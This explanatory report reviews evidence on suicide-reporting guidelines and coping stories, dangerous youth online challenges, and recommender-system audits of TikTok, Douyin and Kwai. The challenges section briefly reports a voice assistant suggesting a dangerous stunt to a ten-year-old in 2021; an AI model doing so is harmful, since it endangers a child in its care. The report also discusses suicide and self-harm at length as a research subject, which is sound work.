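| Avoid photographs, video and links | 11 | 0.99 (0.94 to 1.04) |

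The improvement in reporting on suicide methods is encouraging, because detail about methods has some of the strongest links to imitation. Newspapers showed no sign of giving suicide stories less prominence or repeating them less. The large ratios for help and for coping stories are too uncertain to rely on.

Only three of the studies measured suicides. Together they gave a rate ratio of 0.97, with an interval from 0.84 to 1.11, so the data are compatible with a considerable fall, no change or a moderate rise. They could not have detected a benefit of 1% a year, which is roughly the effect of preventing one celebrity effect. Scotti Requena and colleagues conclude that guidelines do no harm. This interval doesn't show that, but they are probably right, because leaving the suicide method out of a report is unlikely to hurt anyone.

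The three studies also had different results. Austria had the largest fall in suicides. Canada did not match it, even though *Changes in suicide reporting quality and deaths in Ontario* found, in a sample of 988 articles, that reporting improved after the 2009 Canadian guidelines. Some Canadian journalists had opposed the guidelines. In Australia, where journalists helped to write the guidelines and received regular briefings, newspapers got better at following recommendations that had little effect elsewhere, such as taking care when reporting celebrity deaths.

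These ratios don't show how common violations still are. For *Role of media reports in completed and prevented suicide* (2010), Niederkrotenthaler, Voracek and colleagues coded 497 articles from the 11 largest Austrian newspapers in the first half of 2005, 18 years after the country's guidelines appeared. They found that 30% of the articles gave a single cause, 22% described step by step how the person had acted and 14% put the method in the headline. Only 6% gave contact details for a support service. *Media portrayals of assisted suicide before, during, and after legalization changes*, a more recent study of Austrian newspapers, also found that links to help were very rare. In interviews for *Young adult perspectives on media content related to suicide in South India*, one man said he had never seen even a small paragraph about someone overcoming suicidal thoughts.

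Mestas and Arendt coded 14,638 Austrian articles spanning a century. Low-quality reporting increased strongly over that time, and a large amount of it predicted a rise in the annual suicide rate. They acknowledge that the reporting and the suicide rate could share a cause, but the result fits the reasoning behind the guidelines.

### Stories of coping

The first evidence for the Papageno effect came from the same 497 articles. For each one, the researchers compared the number of suicides in the week after publication with the number in an earlier week, in areas where more than 10% of people read the newspaper. They also sorted the articles into four groups. Suicides fell on average after articles in only one group, which mostly described people who had thought of suicide but found another way to cope.

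This was a weak foundation because only 26 articles focused mainly on suicidal thoughts, and articles published in the same area and week shared the same suicide figures, so the effective sample was smaller than the number of articles. Some of the study's other results did not support the guidelines. Suicides tended to rise after articles that quoted experts or gave contact details for support. Naming the person, giving the location or using a photograph, all of which guidelines discourage, had no clear association with suicides.

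The researchers suspected that journalists used experts to make alarming stories seem more serious. If so, a helpline number was a sign of an alarming article and did no harm itself. But the same reasoning weakens the evidence that coping stories are protective, since they may have looked that way because they contained very little alarming material.

Randomised trials avoid this problem because they assign participants at random to what they see. *Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation* (Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues, 2022) pooled six trials with follow-up data on 569 people already vulnerable to suicide. Those who saw a coping story ended with suicidal-thought scores 0.22 standard deviations lower than those who saw unrelated material (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.39). The average person who saw the story scored lower than about 59% of the comparison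 group. Attitudes towards seeking help did not clearly change, and no trial followed people for more than about four weeks.

The full review covered eight trials, four of which found no significant change in suicidal thoughts. WHO therefore overstates the findings when it says that eight trials identified protective effects. WHO also lists young people among the groups who benefit, citing Braun, Till and colleagues (2021), *Effects of suicide prevention videos developed by and targeting adolescents*. In that trial, 299 people aged 14 to 19 watched either a video of an adolescent who got help for suicidal thoughts or a video unrelated to mental health.

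Short posts can apparently work too. In *Social media influencers and the Papageno effect*, Arendt, Till and colleagues (2025) showed 354 Austrian adults ten posts, either by a fictitious influencer who had survived a suicide attempt or about boy scouts. The influencer's posts increased intentions to seek help and reduced suicidal thoughts, especially among people who had more of them at the start. However, the participants were 30 years old on average, and about two-thirds of those who opened the invitation did not complete the study. Participants also answered the same questions before and after the posts, so some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

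The most striking evidence on deaths comes from a 2021 *BMJ* study, described by WHO, of a song by the American hip-hop artist Logic. The song is about a young man who calls a crisis line and recovers, and its title was the line's telephone number. During the 34 days when the song received the most attention on social media, the line received over 9,000 more calls than expected (6.9%), and there were 245 fewer suicides than expected (5.5%).

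The extra calls probably cannot explain the whole fall. If they did, about one in every 37 of them would have prevented a death within those few weeks. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) quotes a much lower risk from Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre. He said that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk die by suicide over the next couple of years. Either the song also helped many people who never called, or part of the fall had another cause. The fall is larger than chance variation would normally produce in a count of that size, but this was one song in one country, with no comparison group.

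### Rules without an editor

WHO wrote its guidance mainly for people who choose what to publish. In its annex on digital media, it asks them to avoid links to suicidal material, moderate comments and encourage people to share stories of coping. It also refers them to #chatsafe, guidelines from the Australian youth mental-health organisation Orygen that are meant to help young people talk about suicide safely online. A teenager who posts about a friend's death has to make the same kinds of decisions as an editor, probably while grieving and without a colleague to check the wording.

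The existing guidelines apply to news about AI systems without changes. When relatives link a death to a chatbot, a headline that names the chatbot as the cause breaks the rule against attributing a death to a single cause, just as a headline that named a break-up would. WHO's advice against publishing final text messages and similar texts also seems to cover extracts from a person's last conversations with a chatbot.

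The rules on methods, locations and images are the easiest to apply to a recommender system because they concern the item itself, so a platform can check a video before recommending it. Software can easily detect whether a helpline number is present, and the 2010 Austrian study used a program to measure how often articles used words expressing certainty. Judging whether a story oversimplifies a death is harder. Scotti Requena and colleagues note that this takes interpretation even when people do the coding.

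The rules on prominence and repetition need rewriting for feeds, because a newspaper has one front page while a feed has a top position for every user. A feed can show one teenager twenty videos about the same death from twenty accounts, even if each account posted only once. The limit would have to apply to what each person sees. Newsrooms have shown no clear improvement on the repetition rule, but a ranking system that keeps a count for each user could follow it exactly.

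A feed could make coping stories more useful by showing them to the vulnerable people who seem to benefit most. The same kind of targeting makes harmful videos more dangerous. WHO also warns that flooding a community with material about suicide can do harm even when the material is meant to help. A feed might flood one person in this way if it keeps recommending recovery stories because they watch them to the end. The effect of ten posts in an experiment is a poor guide to the effect of hundreds.

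Rules about front pages and headlines do not apply to an assistant, but the rule against describing methods matters more in a conversation, because the user may ask for the details a journalist would leave out. The rule against single-cause explanations also applies. A person in despair may say that one failure has ruined everything, and an assistant that just agrees makes the same mistake as a news report that blames a single cause. Coping stories are harder to transfer, because the main trials used accounts from people presented as having lived through a crisis, and an assistant can only pass on someone else's account.

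An article can do little more for a reader in danger than give a helpline number. An assistant can also ask what is wrong and stay in the conversation while the person contacts someone. Saltz and Leibowicz, writing for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, point out that a number alone is not a safety plan, a written list of a person's warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact. They also cite research on adolescents with depression and anxiety in which a direct introduction to the next source of care worked better than an electronic referral. An assistant that gives a number and ends the conversation may satisfy a rule written for newspapers but still leave the person without adequate support. In early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz found that AI companies had not agreed on what a suitable response should contain or when to bring in a human.

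## How often do young people copy dangerous online challenges?

Dangerous challenges have no equivalent of the death registers used in suicide research, which give a date and an official cause for almost every death. An X-ray of a broken wrist doesn't show whether the patient fell off a bicycle or was copying a video, and hospital staff have no particular reason to ask. The available figures come from surveys, poison centres, hospital notes and news reports, each of which misses a different part of the problem.

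### Sorting challenges by intent and danger

The typology that Kobilke and Markiewitz propose has two dimensions: what a challenge is for, and how dangerous it is.

| Purpose of the challenge | Lower danger | Higher danger |
|---|---|---|
| A good cause or personal growth | Saving a little money every week | The Ice Bucket Challenge, because of cold shock |
| Entertainment | Copying a dance | A dance performed beside traffic |
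| Nothing that would justify the risk | An eating dare that makes people sick | A trick that causes a bad fall |

Another version, for policymakers, splits danger into risk (how likely a challenge is to hurt someone) and harm (how bad the injury could be). The Ice Bucket Challenge carries a low risk of severe harm. A regulator might reasonably tolerate a challenge that often causes bruises and act against one that rarely goes wrong but can kill.

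Danger also varies between videos of the same challenge. *The Forensic Mental Health Implications of Social Media Challenges* (Asher, Morris and colleagues, 2024) describes a project in which researchers watched 2,000 videos of the dance beside traffic. They classed a video as dangerous if the police or an ambulance service ought to know about it, and 11% met that standard. Counting every video under the hashtag as a dangerous copy would have given a total about nine times too high.

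Kobilke and Markiewitz found four motives for joining risky challenges in the studies they reviewed: wanting to belong, wanting recognition, fear of missing out, and the urge to defy expectations. The more people in a teenager's circle take part, the more likely the teenager is to join in, although friends may also act alike without copying each other. In some of the material Nazari analysed in *Dares in the Virtual* (2023), people who had done dangerous challenges gave different reasons. Some wrote that others had forced them to take part, and some had used a challenge to cope. Using a painful stunt to cope with distress is close to self-harm, and advice about showing off will not much help a teenager who does this.

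The largest gap in this research is the lack of data on ordinary challenges meant purely as entertainment. These probably make up much of what teenagers see, but almost nobody has studied them except one Italian team. Without data on harmless challenges, nobody can say what share of all participation is dangerous. Prevention is another research gap, according to Nationwide Children's Hospital's *Risky Social Media Challenges* (2026), which summarises a review by the hospital's own researchers.

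### What teenagers report

In 2021 TikTok commissioned Praesidio Safeguarding, a British consultancy, to survey more than 10,000 teenagers, parents and teachers in ten countries. Of the teenagers, 21% said they had taken part in an online challenge, 2% in one they considered risky, and 0.3% in one they considered really dangerous.

TikTok paid for this research and had an obvious interest in a low figure. Teenagers rated the danger themselves, and someone who came through a stunt unhurt may not think of it as very dangerous. The survey also left out children under 13, who appear regularly in hospital reports. But the figure could also be too high, because some teenagers give joke answers to surveys. About half the respondents were teenagers, so 0.3% is only about 15 people, and a few false answers could account for much of it. The true share might be several times higher or lower, but very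 dangerous challenges are probably a small part of what teenagers copy. In a country with 20 million teenagers, 0.3% would still be 60,000 people.

View counts are a poor measure of how many people copy a challenge. About 17 million people posted videos of the Ice Bucket Challenge, and these were watched about 10 billion times, or nearly 600 views per video. That challenge was easy and widely praised, and participants nominated the next person by name, so a frightening challenge probably produces fewer copies per view. This fits a comparison of TikTok challenges that Kobilke and Markiewitz cite, in which dangerous challenges had fewer creators than harmless ones but their videos drew more views, likes and comments on average.

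### Poison centres and hospitals

Poison centres come closest to a running count because they record calls as they happen. *Impact of social media “challenges” on poison center case volume* (2024) examined American poison-centre records for the substances swallowed in four challenges, covering the three months on either side of each challenge's peak in Google searches. Cases among school-aged children increased around the peak for all four substances. Of the 2,169 children in the analysis, 45% had moderate health effects and 6% had major ones.

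However, most of them were probably not copying a dare. The substance with the most cases was taken by 1,609 children with suicidal intent and misused by 266 for other reasons. Most of the suicidal cases also peaked one or two months later than the others. Publicity about the challenge may have brought the substance to mind for young people already in crisis. But adolescent suicidal behaviour also follows the school year, which could produce a later peak without any influence from the challenge. Comparing these substances with others that featured in no challenge would help separate the two explanations. Peaks in the search data may also partly reflect alarm among adults, because parents who read a news story about a challenge may search for it.

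Totals that ignore age and intent can be misleading. Omega Law, an American firm that represents injured people, attributes more than 35,000 emergency visits by under-18s between 2016 and 2020 to a challenge involving one household product. But *The Role of Primary Care Physicians in Curtailing Harmful Social Media Trends* points out that the children who swallow this product are mainly under five, an age when children explore things with their mouths. Omega Law also attributes nearly 85,000 drug-related emergency visits by teenagers in 2022 to challenges, though it concedes that its data do not necessarily establish a causal link.

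Hospital records have the opposite problem, since they can miss challenges altogether. *Severe pediatric burn injuries following a social media trend* (Bonner and Munro, 2026) reports the case of a ten-year-old girl in Scotland whose burns took up to seven weeks to heal. Bonner and Munro know of no standard emergency-department code for an injury that began with something online, and they suspect that embarrassment keeps some patients from saying what happened. As a simple remedy, they suggest that doctors add a fixed phrase such as "internet-related activity" to their notes so that researchers can search for it.

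For now, the best hospital evidence comes from doctors who notice a pattern. In December 2024, a children's trauma centre in Hamburg treated eight patients aged 12 to 14 within ten days, all hurt in the same stunt. *High-velocity trauma by social media* (Sennert, Schoof and colleagues, 2026) reports that six had broken bones, including three with fractures in both arms. The timing supports the link to the challenge, because injuries this severe usually come in the warmer months, when children play outdoors.

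A case series like this shows that children copied the stunt and that it can cause serious injuries. It gives no rate, because nobody knows how many children in Hamburg tried the stunt without being injured, or how many went to another hospital. Sennert and colleagues acknowledge that eight patients cannot show whether such a trend could overwhelm emergency departments.

### Why deaths are hard to count

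The choking game is much older than social media. Texas A&M's *Education Professors On 'The Choking Game' And Other Social Media Challenges* says that many such games go back more than a generation, and roughly estimates that 10% of American teenagers may have played this kind of game at least once. It can kill on any attempt. In 2008 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported 82 deaths from it among young people over about 12 years. About 87% of those who died were boys, the average age was just over 13, and most had been alone.

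The 10% figure is more than thirty times the share of teenagers in TikTok's survey who reported taking part in a really dangerous challenge. The two figures do not necessarily conflict, because many players probably learned the game from a friend or sibling and would not think of it as an online challenge, and some would not call it very dangerous. The gap shows how much an estimate depends on the wording of the question.

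Deaths without witnesses are hard to classify because a coroner has to work out what the young person intended. Some deaths from the choking game may be recorded as suicides, and an unsure investigator who prefers to call a death an accident could record a suicide as one. Knowing that the young person had taken part in challenges does not settle which it was. *Social media use of adolescents who died by suicide* reports, from interviews with people who knew the adolescents, that five of the adolescents had taken part in challenges, including one boy who had tried a choking challenge.

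The CDC identified the 82 deaths through news reports, so its count depended on whether reporters had heard of the choking game. More than half of the deaths were in 2005 and 2006. YouTube opened in 2005, so videos may have helped to spread the game, but reporters may also have started to recognise it in the kinds of deaths that earlier stories had described as accidents or suicides. Bereaved families have since sued TikTok over deaths they link to choking videos. The lawsuits have made more cases public, but they have not made the overall count more complete.

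### Why a third of published cases is not a third of participants

The most alarming numbers come from published medical cases. *Risky social media challenges* (Middelberg, Mason and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 54 articles published between 2010 and 2024. According to Academic Jobs' *Top 10 Social Media Challenges That Can Kill You*, 33% of the cases ended in death, 29% ended in permanent harm, and 67% needed emergency care.

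These percentages describe the cases that doctors and researchers chose to write about. Journals have little reason to publish the case of a teenager who tried a stunt and got only a sore arm. Suppose that 100,000 people try a stunt, 500 need treatment and three die. If doctors publish nine cases, including all three deaths, then a third of the published cases are fatal, although the risk of death for participants is three in 100,000. The real percentages cannot be risks either, because if one in ten American teenagers had played the choking game and a third of them had died, there would have been hundreds of thousands of deaths.

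Case reports are more useful for learning which injuries can happen than how often they happen. Burns were the most common injury in the review, at 48%, and adolescents aged 12 to 17 featured in 74% of the discussions. These shares are uncertain because journals are more likely to publish a report of a rare, disfiguring burn than one of a sprained ankle.

### Challenges that spread through warnings

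Blue Whale was supposedly an online game in which an organiser set teenagers a series of tasks that ended in suicide. Momo was a similar story about a frightening character who sent children dangerous instructions. Both stories alarmed parents, schools and police in many countries, but there is very little evidence that either challenge existed in the form people feared.

Some researchers have not been sceptical enough about Blue Whale. Asher and colleagues present it as a real game that began in Russia in 2013, but Khasawneh, Chalil Madathil and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the Self-Harm and Suicide Contagion Effects of the Blue Whale Challenge*, found insufficient evidence that it existed. A Russian court did convict a man in 2017 of inciting two teenage girls to suicide, but this does not show that an organised game had spread around the world. Even so, Blue Whale was the most studied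 challenge in Kobilke and Markiewitz's review, appearing in 22 of the 66 studies, and Momo appeared in seven. Much of the research on dangerous challenges is therefore about things that may never have happened, or may have happened only after people had heard the rumour.

Folklorists call the acting out of a legend ostension, and Elizabeth Tucker has applied the idea to Blue Whale. Even if no game existed when the story began, once enough people believe it, a cruel person can pose as the game's organiser and an unhappy teenager who goes looking for one can find that person. The study of adolescents who died by suicide describes a girl who had talked about joining Blue Whale with a friend and had contacted a supposed organiser online. As far as those who knew her could tell, she never did any of the more dangerous tasks.

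A warning can advertise a stunt because it has to reach people who have never heard of it. It usually names the stunt, which is enough to search for it, and often describes the act. Saying that the challenge is "sweeping" through schools also implies that many other teenagers are doing it. Suppose 1,000 teenagers in a city know about a stunt and, without a warning, ten of them will copy it. A warning reaches all 1,000 and 49,000 others. If it halves the risk among those who already knew, it prevents five copies. But if more than about one in 10,000 of the others try the stunt because of the warning, it causes more copies than it prevents. If the challenge is a hoax, there are no copies to prevent, so the warning creates a risk without this benefit.

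The Momo scare in Britain in February 2019 followed this pattern. Warnings spread through local Facebook groups, schools, police forces and newspapers. Charities said they knew of no confirmed evidence that Momo had harmed a child. One of them, the NSPCC, said it had received more calls about Momo from journalists than from worried parents.

Studies show that posts about dangerous challenges can attract a lot of attention. Khasawneh and colleagues found that many Blue Whale posts aimed to raise awareness or discourage participation, but some of these did not follow the usual advice on discussing suicide safely. In an earlier study, Kobilke and Markiewitz found that harmful content about Momo on YouTube drew unusually high engagement. The American Academy of Pediatrics reports that, in a study of choking-game videos, about a quarter tried to discourage viewers. These had more views and more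 "thumbs down" ratings than the other videos. The extra views could mean that the warnings reached people who needed them, or that they introduced the game to people who did not know it.

None of this establishes that a warning led anybody to take part, but the possibility is serious enough to affect what adults should do. Our Safer Schools, a British safeguarding service, advises that the wrong response to a challenge or hoax might increase the overall risk. The American Academy of Pediatrics suggests that doctors ask adolescents whether anything on social media has worried them lately, which avoids naming a stunt. Articles that rank the deadliest challenges, by contrast, name and explain each one. Bonner and Munro report that some platforms show AI-generated warnings in response to certain search terms. These warnings are less likely to advertise a stunt, because the reader has already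 gone looking for something.

### Pranks made with generative AI

Generative AI has made one kind of prank much easier to copy. In October 2025, teenagers on TikTok and Snapchat were sending their parents AI-generated pictures of a stranger inside the family home, then posting the parents' panicked replies. Police in Salem, Massachusetts, warned that when someone reports the intruder, officers do not know it is a prank and respond as they would to a burglary in progress, which can be dangerous. Police in Dorset, England, said they sent officers after a call from a very worried parent and then found that the picture was a joke.

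Both forces described fright and wasted police time, not injuries. The main physical danger is to whoever is in the house when police arrive expecting an intruder. In most dangerous challenges, by contrast, participants mainly risk hurting themselves. A teenager who would never attempt a physical stunt may see no risk in sending a picture.

Such a prank could spread quickly because it is so easy to reproduce, and the ability to reproduce a behavior is one of Bandura's conditions for imitation. Many physical stunts require some strength, nerve or equipment. A prank made with an image generator requires almost none, so almost anyone who sees it can repeat it within minutes. Generated video could also make physical stunts look safer than they are by showing someone unhurt after a fall that would injure a real person. AI can also pass on existing stunts. In 2021, a voice assistant suggested one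 to a ten-year-old.

### How much of the danger is new?

The dares themselves are mostly old, and the clearest change is how fast they spread. Playground games used to move from school to school as children met, but the stunt that injured eight children in Hamburg also caused serious injuries in other countries, according to Sennert and colleagues. Hospitals may now see several cases of an unusual injury in one week and then none for months. A teenager who once would have performed for a few friends can also now hope for approval from thousands of strangers.

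The growth in published reports is weak evidence that the danger is growing. People now film stunts on their phones that would once have gone unrecorded, and doctors have a name for injuries they might previously have put down to horseplay. Cornell and Peden describe research on injuries and deaths related to social media as still limited, so the number of papers could rise as more researchers take up the subject, even if the number of injuries stays the same.

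Hospitals could test whether a challenge causes extra injuries, without knowing why any particular child was hurt, by counting all injuries of the relevant type in the weeks when the stunt was popular and comparing the total with the same weeks in earlier years. If the total rose, the challenge probably caused extra injuries. If it stayed the same, the challenge may have replaced other dangerous play or been too rare to affect the total noticeably. The out-of-season fractures in Hamburg suggest that at least some injuries are additional. The safest conclusion about the choking game is that it was already a lethal practice before social media and that nobody knows how much videos have increased it.

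## How do recommender systems bring dangerous content to young people?

A teenager can come across a dangerous video because a friend sends it, because she searches for it, or because a recommender system picks it for her. The system can show her a video that no one decided to send or look for. It can also build on the other two routes, since her searches and how long she watches affect what it shows her next.

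### The feedback loop

A girl who has had a bad week might search for a phrase about loneliness, or stop scrolling for 20 seconds when a video about self-harm appears. The recommender system then raises its estimate of how likely she is to finish similar videos and ranks them higher for her. She sees more of them, and each time she lingers on one, the estimate rises again. Her watch time doesn't show whether she stopped because she was curious, frightened or upset.

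A simplified rule shows how quickly this can build up. Suppose that each day's feed reflects how she divided her watch time the day before. Let *s* be the share of her feed taken up by distressing videos, and *w* the number of times longer she watches them than other videos. Then:

tomorrow's share = *s* × *w* ÷ (*s* × *w* + 1 − *s*)

If dangerous videos start at 5% of a young person's feed and she watches them twice as long as other videos, their share rises to 10%, 17%, 30% and then 46% over four days. She does not have to search for them again or like any of them. If she watches them half as long as other videos, their share falls to 0.3% in the same time but never reaches zero.

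Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, measured the feedback loop on TikTok itself, using bots with set interests. TikTok strongly amplified videos matching those interests, usually within the first 200 videos. That is a little over two days' viewing for the median user, who watches about 90 videos a day, according to research cited by Xue, Corso and colleagues (2025) in *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok*. The bots' feeds also became less varied, though some variety remained, and the more TikTok amplified an interest, the fewer new hashtags the bots came across. These findings are about interests in general, and the same fast response to an interest in football would only show that the recommender works as intended.

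In this simplified rule, only the feed changes, but the girl's tastes might change too if weeks of such videos make her more interested in them. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) models this second loop. In the model, recommending what users are most likely to click on also minimises harm when preferences are fixed, but clicks and safety conflict once recommendations start to change what people want. That result depends on how the model defines harm, and it is hard to apply to someone who already lingers on distressing videos when she feels worst.

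### A week on TikTok with 30 test accounts

Jamie and colleagues tested whether TikTok treats a search for help differently from an expression of distress. They opened 30 new accounts with American internet addresses and ran them from 1 to 7 January 2026. The accounts searched only on the first day, half for phrases such as "I feel depressed and lonely" and half for phrases such as "depression help".

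Each account then scrolled through 40 recommended videos a day while a language model used screenshots to classify which ones were about mental health. A third of the accounts watched those videos for about 32 seconds and skipped the rest after about seven. Another third skipped the mental health videos and watched the others for longer, and the remaining accounts watched every video for six to eight seconds. The two kinds of search and three viewing patterns gave six conditions, with five accounts in each. The accounts collected 8,727 videos in total.

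| What the account did with mental-health videos | Share of such videos after a search expressing distress | Share after a search for help |
|---|---|---|
| Lingered on them | 45% | 45% |
| Watched them as briefly as everything else | 20% | 16% |
| Skipped them | 13% | 11% |

What the accounts did after the search affected their feeds far more than what they had searched for. All six groups started with a similar share of these videos on the first day. On the second day, the share dropped sharply for accounts that did not linger on them, but it kept rising for several days for accounts that did. TikTok still limited the increase. Under the simplified rule, accounts that watched these videos more than four times as long as others would have passed 90% within two days, but the real feeds levelled off at around half that.

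The model's labels were only moderately accurate, and the errors affect the low figures most. When one person checked 100 videos, the model had caught every mental-health video, but only 63% of the videos it flagged were about mental health. It flagged about 25% of all videos in the audit, so roughly 16% of all videos were flagged correctly and 9% by mistake. The mistakes came from the 84% of videos that weren't about mental health, so the model wrongly flagged about one in nine of those. It would therefore flag about 11% of a feed with no mental-health videos, which is roughly the figure for the skipping accounts. Correcting for these errors lowers the figure for the lingering accounts only from 45% to about 38%.

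The difference between lingering and skipping is therefore probably even larger than it appears in the table. But the correction weakens another of Jamie and colleagues' conclusions, that a single search has a lasting effect on the feed. Every account in the audit also searched at least once, so there is no normal level for comparison.

Potentially harmful videos kept appearing in every condition, including after searches for help. The largest groups were videos that brushed off distress with forced cheerfulness and videos that encouraged people to diagnose themselves, but videos about suicide and self-harm were only slightly less common. The potentially harmful videos were harder to label, and the labelling scored 65 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed videos and false alarms.

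Searching for help may have reduced the share of potentially harmful videos. Among the accounts that lingered, the model labelled 18% of all videos as potentially harmful after a search for help, compared with 27% after a search expressing distress. However, the paper also gives figures of 43% and 42%, respectively, for the recommended feed alone. The two sets of figures cannot both be right, because the feed supplied about 40 of the 42 videos in an average session. The audit is good evidence that harmful videos persist after a search for help, but it does not show how common they are.

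### Douyin and Kwai

*When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these audits, covers two Chinese apps, Douyin (TikTok's counterpart in China) and its rival Kwai. The researchers used simulated teenage accounts to collect 186,727 videos over six months. Some accounts had no history, while others had first liked a few ordinary videos and followed popular creators. An AI model trained on 3,160 hand-labelled videos flagged 10,268 of the 168,165 videos from standard feeds, or 6.11%, as potentially harmful to teenagers.

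Of the flagged videos, 53.2% showed minors in a sexualised way, 16.8% showed life-threatening stunts and other risk-taking, and 3.8% showed self-injury or extreme body modification. The last two categories made up about 1% and 0.2% of the whole feed. A teenager who watched 90 videos a day would see roughly one video of life-threatening behaviour a day and one of self-injury or extreme body modification every five days.

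These figures are probably too high. The model had a precision of 96% in testing, but half of the test videos were harmful. Most videos in a real feed are harmless, so even a low rate of false alarms produces many mistakes. The model wrongly flagged 3.4% of harmless videos in the main test and 4.3% in a second test. At those rates, more than half of the 6.11% would be mistakes. The error rate in the feeds must have been somewhat lower, because in some months the model flagged only about 3% of everything an account saw. The true share of harmful videos was probably between 3% and 6%.

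The 6.11% also averages two very different periods. In September 2025 the Chinese authorities began a crackdown on harmful videos involving minors. Zhou and colleagues followed two accounts before and after it:

| Account | July 2025 | October 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 14.6% | 2.9% | 3.1% |
| Some likes and follows | 12.9% | 3.1% | 3.9% |

The share of flagged videos fell by more than three-quarters and stayed low. This evidence comes from only two accounts, and July falls in the Chinese school holidays, when teenagers may post more stunts. But the removal of individual videos also suggests that the crackdown caused the drop. Only 38% of the harmful videos found on Kwai in June were still online six months later, while 96% of those found in October, after the crackdown, were still online three months later. This would fit a large clear-out in September, followed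 by a return to slow removal.

Zhou and colleagues also analysed 51,287 comments on the flagged videos. Under videos of self-injury and extreme body modification, 3.5% of comments stated an intention to copy what the video showed. This is some of the most direct evidence in any audit that viewers think about imitation, but the example given is about piercings, and the paper does not report how many of the other comments were about self-harm. The commenters' ages are unknown, and people write many things online that they never do. More than a fifth of comments in the same category were negative. Across all categories, a third of comments mentioned another user, often with no other text. People commonly do this to show a friend a video, so some viewers of harmful videos will have come to them through a friend.

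Opening the comments on videos, without liking or writing anything, may be enough to change a feed sharply. One account did this on more than 50 harmful videos on 6 December. Flagged videos made up 32% of its feed that day and 51% the next, up from 4% in October. They stayed above 41% until 10 December and then fell to 12% or 13%. Zhou and colleagues describe the account's behaviour as minimal engagement, but opening the comments on that many harmful videos in a day is a lot for a real teenager. They ran no matching account that didn't open comments, so something else could have contributed to the rise.

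Both apps also have a restricted setting called Youth Mode. The model flagged none of the 5,863 Douyin videos and none of the 2,688 Kwai videos collected with this setting on. But in a survey of 683 pupils at two Chinese schools, only 42% of those aged 12 and 13 used it, and only 31% of those aged 16 and 17. Most of the older pupils who did not use it thought it unnecessary, and many others found it dull or too restrictive. Pupils who enjoy dangerous videos are probably the least likely to switch it on.

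The survey is a useful check on the simulated accounts because its respondents were real teenagers. Between 39% and 51% of them, depending on age, said they had seen dangerous stunts or reckless driving. Between 18% and 28% said they had seen material about body modification, self-harm, depression or suicide, though that wording would include a helpful video about depression.

The pupils also rated, from 1 to 5, how strongly such videos made them want to imitate the behaviour. Zhou and colleagues sorted the pupils into two groups by their answers to this and two similar questions. About two-thirds averaged 1.2 for imitation, and the other third averaged 2.7. The sorting method always produces separate groups, so the real division may be less sharp. But the result is consistent with the older idea that exposure affects a minority much more than everyone else.

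### Do younger accounts see less?

In *Protecting Young Users on Social Media*, Eltaher, Gajula and colleagues (2026) found that accounts registered to 13-year-olds received more harmful material than adult accounts in most of their comparisons, even though platforms say they give minors extra protection. They labelled 3,000 recommended videos by hand, using two accounts for each combination of age, platform and behaviour.

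| Feed | Harmful videos, age 13 | Harmful videos, age 18 |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube, scrolling only | 15.0% | 8.2% |
| Instagram, scrolling only | 14.2% | 8.2% |
| TikTok, scrolling only | 7.8% | 5.7% |
| TikTok, with searches | 7.8% | 4.7% |
| YouTube, with searches | 8.0% | 8.3% |

Reviewers rated nearly all of these videos as low in severity, a level that included satire and jokes about sensitive subjects. The definition of harm covered everything from hate speech to spam. Self-harm, eating disorders and dangerous challenges formed a single category, and reviewers rated none of its videos shown to the 13-year-olds' accounts as highly severe. The preprint of the same study, by Eltaher, Miralles-Pechuán and colleagues (2025), adds that the researchers chose YouTube's least restrictive parental settings for the younger accounts, so the 15% describes children whose parents chose those settings.

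Xue and colleagues' audit of TikTok in Italy found almost no difference by age in how much harmful content accounts were shown. It used ten accounts registered as 13-year-olds and ten registered as just over 18, each watching 88 videos a day for four days. The median share of harmful videos was 2.3% for the younger accounts and 3.4% for the older ones. When one account of each age searched for terms related to harm, about 28% of the results were harmful for both. Zhou and colleagues also found that an account's declared age made no consistent difference on the Chinese apps.

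The Italian labels were poor, however. A language model assigned them from the text descriptions alone, and human reviewers agreed with only 59% of its "harmful" labels. The reviewers' own labels gave a different result. They examined 50 videos from each age group, half of them from searches, and judged 26 of the adults' videos harmful but only 15 of the teenagers'. The sample is small, and the reviewers often disagreed about what counted as harmful, but the difference suggests that TikTok's protections had some effect.

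The Italian audit also helps explain why the studies disagree. Its ten younger accounts had the same settings and scrolled the same way, but harmful videos made up 14% and 25% of what two of them received, compared with a median of 2.3%. If identical accounts can differ this much, a comparison of two accounts per age could easily produce a gap like YouTube's by chance. These audits show that an account registered to a 13-year-old still receives some harmful material, but none establishes that platforms send more of it to younger teenagers.

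### How an account can reach an alarming percentage

Campaign groups tend to report the highest figures. Eltaher and colleagues describe several of these groups' audits of TikTok. Amnesty International (2023) ran 40 accounts registered as 13-year-olds. Within five or six hours, nearly half of the videos shown to accounts that had expressed an interest in mental health were potentially harmful. The advocacy group Ekō (2023) found that TikTok recommended more suicide-related videos after ten minutes of limited engagement with them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2022) reported that its simulated teenage accounts received suicide-related content within 2.6 minutes.

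The high percentages depend on seeding, which means giving an account an interest before measuring what it receives. A researcher might search for a topic, follow creators who post about it, or watch every such video to the end. Under the simplified rule given earlier, if 1% of an account's videos are harmful at first and it watches them five times as long as others, the harmful share reaches 86% after four rounds. In a real system, the share would probably level off sooner, as it did on TikTok in Jamie and colleagues' audit. The final percentage depends as much on how consistently the account behaved as on the platform. Few teenagers watch as consistently as a test account, because they get bored or stop to message friends.

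Seeding is still a legitimate test. Car makers crash cars into walls even though most drivers never hit one, and a safe feed should recommend fewer self-harm videos when an account registered to a 13-year-old watches one after another. But the result doesn't show what a typical teenager sees. To estimate that, a researcher needs to know how many teenagers behave like the seeded account.

Suppose 2% of teenagers do, and 45% of their feed is harmful, while everyone else's feed is 1% harmful. The average across all teenagers is then only 1.9%, so a platform could truthfully report that harmful videos are rare, and the seeded audit would also be accurate. But the 2% would receive almost half of all harmful views. If they are also the teenagers most likely to copy what they see, this is the concentration that changed the result in the earlier calculation of amplification.

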